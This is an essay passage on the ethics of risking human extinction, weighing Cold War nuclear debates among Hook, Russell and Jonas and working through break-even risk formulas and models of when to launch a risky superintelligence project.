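Hook's essay in the symposium *The Cold War and the West* is more moderate than that. He denied that a nuclear war would probably destroy humanity, and he was convinced there would be no such war if the West stayed ready to fight one. He was therefore accepting what he thought was a small risk of extinction. He also denied that war and surrender were the only options. He thought the balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under supervision. If the West disarmed alone, he argued, it might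 end up "both Red and Dead", since a nuclear-armed China might fight the Soviet Union.

Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, replied that even if Communism were as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it, as all past tyrannies had eventually been reformed or removed. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible," he wrote, but nobody can build anything on a world of corpses. He gave the example of the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated Genghis Khan's horrible reign from Kublai Khan's admirable one. He later admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own appeal to hope was not a logical argument.

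Russell conceded more than he needed to, because his case requires only that tyrannies sometimes improve, not that they usually do. If life under a tyranny is no worse than not existing, even a small chance of recovery makes the tyranny better than extinction.

Russell also doubted that a nuclear war could protect freedom. The strategist Herman Kahn, who defended such a war in some circumstances, conceded that even at best it would lead to "disaster socialism". Russell expected harsh governments that rationed every necessity. People who risked extinction by fighting to avert a tyranny might therefore still end up living under one.

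Russell also asked how Western dislike of Communism could give anyone the right to kill countless people in India and Africa who only wanted to be left alone. This objection holds even if Soviet rule would have been as terrible as Hook feared. A Western government could perhaps presume that its own citizens would rather risk death than live under Soviet rule, but it had no grounds to presume this about people in neutral countries.

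Hook replied that if fear of a terrible death justifies surrender, those who died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight. Jonas's distinction between a nation and humanity answers this, because the people who resisted Hitler risked their own lives, and in some cases their countries, but humanity would have survived their defeat.

Some of Hook's opponents also claimed that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody will survive. Hook called this a monstrous doctrine and compared it to saying that passengers may behave like beasts in the rush to the lifeboats once all seems lost. He was right that the passengers still have a duty to behave decently, but that duty does not give anyone permission to sink the ship.

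Jonas himself considered a harder case, a Hitler with nuclear weapons. He had fought against Nazi Germany in the British army. In a lecture in Connecticut in 1964, he asked whether a war against a new Hitler would still be legitimate now that war could destroy humanity. Michael Bongardt recounts in *Der Ökologe und der Krieg* (2017) that Jonas left the question open. He thought fighting would be morally defensible and refusing to fight at least as defensible. The absolute rule he published fifteen years later forbids such a war if it might end humanity, though he had earlier thought it defensible.

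The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without a nuclear war. This fits both Russell's belief that tyrannies end and Hook's belief that deterrence could work. It does not show how large the risk was, since people could have survived a large risk by luck.

### How likely, how lasting and how bad

Break-even risk shows what the two sides disagreed about. Let extinction be worth 0 and a decent future 1, and let t be the value of the terrible future. If refusing a gamble leads to the terrible future with probability q, refusing is worth 1 − q × (1 − t). A gamble that avoids this future but ends humanity with probability p is worth 1 − p. The break-even risk is therefore

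p = q × (1 − t).

The table applies this to a terrible future that has a 10% chance of happening if people refuse the gamble.

| Terrible future | Its value | Break-even risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worthless century, followed by 9,900 decent years | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| A permanent loss of half of what makes life good | 0.5 | 5% |
| A permanent tyranny no better than extinction | 0 | 10% |
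| Permanent misery, as bad as a decent future is good | −1 | 20% |

Jaspers's claim that the two dangers weigh equally belongs in the third row, and Russell's belief that tyrannies end belongs in the first. The two men could agree about how terrible total rule is while it lasts and still differ a hundredfold about how much risk is justified to prevent it. Someone who counts only people now alive will see less difference between these two rows, because a tyranny that lasts a century would last the rest of those people's lives.

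If the gamble would make the terrible future less likely but not rule it out, q is the reduction in its probability. A war that cut the chance of tyranny from 10% to 8% would justify a fifth of the risk in each row. Russell feared that war would make tyranny more likely, in which case it would justify no risk.

### Could a tyranny be permanent?

Hook gave reasons to think a nuclear-armed world tyranny would be unusually hard to overthrow. Resistance movements under Hitler could look to countries that were still free or still fighting him, but a world government would leave no such countries. A dictatorship with the world's only nuclear weapons could also threaten to destroy a town unless it handed over its rebels. Hook expected that people who had already surrendered to save lives would then urge the rebels to give themselves up, to spare the women and children.

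The economist Bryan Caplan developed a similar argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought totalitarian regimes had been fragile partly because later leaders lacked their founders' zeal, and partly because people could see freer and richer countries abroad. Technology that kept a dictator alive for centuries could remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

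Even if Caplan is right, a thousand worthless years would be only a tenth of a percent of a million-year future. By the formula, avoiding a 5% chance of them would justify an extinction risk of about one in 20,000. Justifying a risk of several percent would require showing that the tyranny would last for most of humanity's future, and no government has lasted for even a small part of that time.

A permanent tyranny would be a problem for Jonas as well. If nobody could ever again act on their own judgment, people would have lost the capacity for responsibility that he thinks makes them human. Gambling to prevent this would endanger humanity's existence, while refusing to gamble would endanger its essence. His absolute rule protects both, so people cannot use it to choose between the two risks.

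### Futures worse than extinction

Some researchers worry about futures that contain far more suffering than all of history, a danger they call s-risk. One example is a civilisation that creates vast numbers of conscious computer programs and mistreats them as mere tools. If such a future is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it could justify accepting a great risk of extinction to avert it. A future valued at −1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000 gives a break-even risk of about 10%. If its probability were one in 1,000, even certain extinction would be slightly better than refusing the gamble.

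This reasoning resembles Pascal's, with an enormous evil in place of an enormous good. By changing the value from −1,000 to −1,000,000, a writer can justify a thousand times as much risk without any new evidence that the suffering is likely. Under Shue's test, anyone who would stake humanity to prevent such a future should first be able to describe how it would come about and show that the conditions for it are already developing.

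A future with trillions of suffering computer minds requires very advanced computers, so refusing to develop such computers is one way to prevent it. The danger of that future is a reason to develop a risky technology only if somebody else is likely to create those minds anyway and the technology would stop them.

Jonas would also resist the idea that humanity should risk extinction merely to avoid unhappiness, since he thought it ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. His view is hard to accept in the worst cases. Someone can believe that humanity should endure great misery without believing that people should live in permanent torment so that somebody exists.

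### If a rival might build it first

The fear of a terrible future is easy to exploit, and one of its most common forms is the fear that a rival will build a dangerous technology first. The clearest example is the atomic bomb, whose makers thought German scientists were well on the way to building one and might win the war with it. Russell does not blame them for thinking the work urgent, but after the war they were astonished to discover that the Germans had been nowhere near success.

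Their mistake was understandable, since Germany was a secretive enemy with excellent physicists. But governments usually have to guess how far a rival has got, and the people making the guess may have their own reasons to continue. The philosopher Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas, accused the leaders he called "lords of the bomb" of risking annihilation for the sake of wealth and comfort. He also described his arguments about the bomb as starkly opposed to those of Jaspers, according to *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025). If Anders was right about the leaders' motives, the threats they described could still have been real, but there would be reason to ask for evidence from somebody with less to gain.

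People may also assume too quickly that a technology is safe in their own hands. Bouvier (2024), in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?*, observes that in Jaspers's book the bomb seems acceptable on the American side and monstrous on the Communist one. That could be a fair judgment about how each side would use a weapon, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from the technology itself. A superintelligence that nobody can control would be about as dangerous whichever country built it.

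Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival will build a dangerous technology if we do not, and that the rival's version would carry a 20% risk of extinction. Holding back then carries a 12% risk. If we could stop the rival by building a version with a 10% risk, we should build it. But our project might make the rival hurry, so that both sides neglect safety and the first version finished carries a 20% risk. Building would then be worse than holding back, yet each side could cite the other's haste, which it had helped to cause, as proof that it had no choice.

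The nuclear arms race developed much like this. In June 1945, seven scientists warned the American government in the Franck Report that a race would begin as soon as the United States revealed its bomb, and that other countries might catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb almost exactly four years after Hiroshima. The scientists had recommended international control. Hook stresses that the United States later offered to give up its monopoly to an international organisation and that the Soviet Union refused. Even if an offer to stop fails, it tests the claim that a race is unavoidable.

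Russell thought the same excuse was much weaker for the hydrogen bomb. The United States began work on it in peacetime, when it was clear that the Soviet Union would have one at about the same time and that neither side could win by using it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work on the atomic bomb, opposed the new project.

Someone who justifies the risk by pointing to a wicked rival must therefore also show that the rival is likely to succeed, that its success would be much worse than ours, and that our project makes its success less likely. The last condition is the easiest to forget, but a country that builds a weapon first usually does not stop others from building it later.

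### When every option risks extinction

In other cases, refusing the gamble exposes humanity to extinction from another cause. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and defend people against engineered diseases. He also thinks the background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe without the project, will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear. A rule against ever staking humanity cannot settle the choice here, just as it could not if only a dangerous defence could stop an asteroid, so people can only compare the risks.

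Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is then 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. If a technology would end this risk at once, launching it now improves humanity's chance of surviving the century only if the transition risk is below 9.5%. If it would only halve the annual risk, the limit falls to 4.9%.

The limit also depends on how long the danger would otherwise last. Over a thousand years, a background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of extinction. If that risk lasted forever, humanity would certainly die out eventually, and any transition risk short of certainty would be better than never launching. But people who decline to launch today can still launch later or find another way to reduce the danger, so few of them face a choice between launching now and never launching.

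The 0.1% figure is a guess, but not an arbitrary one. Ord's estimate for this century comes to a little under 0.1% a year without the part he attributed to AI. The Metaculus forecast comes to about 0.03%. Excluding AI matters because the danger a project creates is not a reason to undertake it. The danger from other people's AI could be a reason, but only if the project would reduce it.

### How long to wait

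Damon Binder published a simple model of this choice in 2021. The model has only two final outcomes, success and extinction, and the aim is to make success as likely as possible. As Bostrom summarises the result, people should launch when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the background risk.

Let r be the yearly background risk, and let S be the chance that a launch would succeed at a given time. Humanity survives until year t with probability e^(−rt), so the overall chance of success is

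e^(−rt) × S.

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion r but raises the second, S, as safety improves. Waiting therefore helps as long as S grows by a larger proportion than r each year.

Now let the transition risk be R, so that S = 1 − R, and suppose that R falls at a constant rate k. Then S rises by kR a year, and people should stop waiting when kR = r × (1 − R). Solving for R gives the risk at which they should launch:

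R = r / (r + k).

If the transition risk halves every ten years, k is about 0.069. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people should launch when the transition risk has fallen to 1.4%. If the transition risk starts at 10%, it takes about 28 years to fall that far.

This is the same rule as for Bostrom's heart patient, assuming nobody dies after a successful launch. For an individual, r is her yearly chance of dying, which Bostrom sets at 2.5%. She should launch as soon as the risk is below about 27%. The risk is only 10%, so she should launch now.

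| Wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives to safety | Chance that a person now alive does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 years | 5% | 94% | 74% |
| 28 years | 1.4% | 96% | 49% |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 95% | 29% |
| 100 years | 0.01% | 90% | 8% |

The answers differ because ordinary deaths do not endanger the species. During a 28-year wait, about half of the people in this example would die, but others would be born.

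The individual's case for launching now is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, people now alive should launch when the risk falls to about 10.3%. If the risk starts at 10%, they would gain almost nothing by launching immediately instead of waiting a little.

The best wait for humanity depends heavily on the background risk. It rises to about 45 years if that risk is 0.03% a year and falls to about six years if it is 0.5%. Above roughly 0.8% a year, launching at once is best. The same is true if safety research is so slow that the transition risk takes a century to halve, because humanity would then be more likely to perish while waiting than to benefit from the wait.

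Reducing the background risk by other means makes waiting more attractive. Suppose treaties and better defences against disease cut it from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. The best wait then grows from 28 years to 38, and humanity's overall chance of success rises from about 96% to 97%. People who cite other dangers as a reason to pursue a risky technology therefore have reason to support these measures too.

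The model is too simple to set an actual date. It assumes that safety research continues during the wait, that nobody else launches first, and that success removes every later danger. It also leaves out futures in which people survive in misery. But it shows what someone must estimate before claiming that humanity needs a dangerous technology to protect itself. With a background risk near 0.1% and safety improving at a reasonable pace, the acceptable transition risk is about 1%, far below the 30% that some of Bostrom's calculations for living people allow.

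Governments may want to launch earlier than is best for humanity. A country that sees a 1% yearly chance of destruction by its enemies would accept a transition risk of almost 13% in this example, nine times the level that would be best for humanity. Safety research can even make this problem worse. If a new technique cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the country would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait. Its rivals would have less time to negotiate an agreement that might have prevented the launch.

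### Growth as a way to safety

Humanity might also escape its present dangers by becoming richer. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that people now live in a "time of perils", in which they can build weapons that could end civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. According to Bostrom, he concluded that faster economic growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the near-term risk.

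The argument depends on safety being a luxury, meaning that people are willing to spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. This happens because extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, while staying alive does not. Rich countries already spend a larger share of their income on health. But the value of extra consumption has to fall quickly enough, as it does in the economists' models when γ is above 1.

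Growth must also not create dangers faster than people can pay to remove them. Suppose the time of perils would last 100 years at a risk of 0.2% a year, or 18% in total. If doubling the rate of growth shortened the period to 50 years, the total would fall to about 10% at the same yearly risk, or to 14% if the yearly risk rose to 0.3%. The total would stay at 18% if the yearly risk doubled to 0.4%.

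Whether the yearly risk rises this much depends on where the danger comes from. The chance of nuclear war builds up with each year that countries keep their missiles, so reaching a safer world sooner reduces it. The danger of testing a new kind of bomb comes from the test itself, so doing ten tests in five years is no safer than doing them in ten years. The faster schedule may be more dangerous, because people have less time to learn between tests.

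In a later version of the paper, from 2024, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell took up this distinction. They argued that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and grow rich enough to pay for safety sooner. They allowed for exceptions when governments respond poorly or when the speed of progress itself adds to the danger.

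The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the original model treats consumption as the source of the danger. This fits climate change, since people who consume more tend to burn more fuel, but it fits engineered diseases and AI less well, because those dangers come from what people know how to build, and a richer society may learn to build more of them. Thorstad also doubts that humanity will become very safe merely by surviving the next few centuries.

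Governments may also fail to spend the new wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's original model, society considers everyone's future when it chooses how much to spend on safety. But a company that gains from a dangerous product while others bear most of the risk has much less reason to be careful, however rich it becomes.

Even if Aschenbrenner is right about ordinary growth, his argument offers limited support for a gamble on superintelligence. Cheaper energy or better medicine can make people richer without risking everyone's life, and the extra wealth could pay for safety research. If superintelligence produces the growth, people face the risks of the transition before they have the wealth that he expects to make them more careful.
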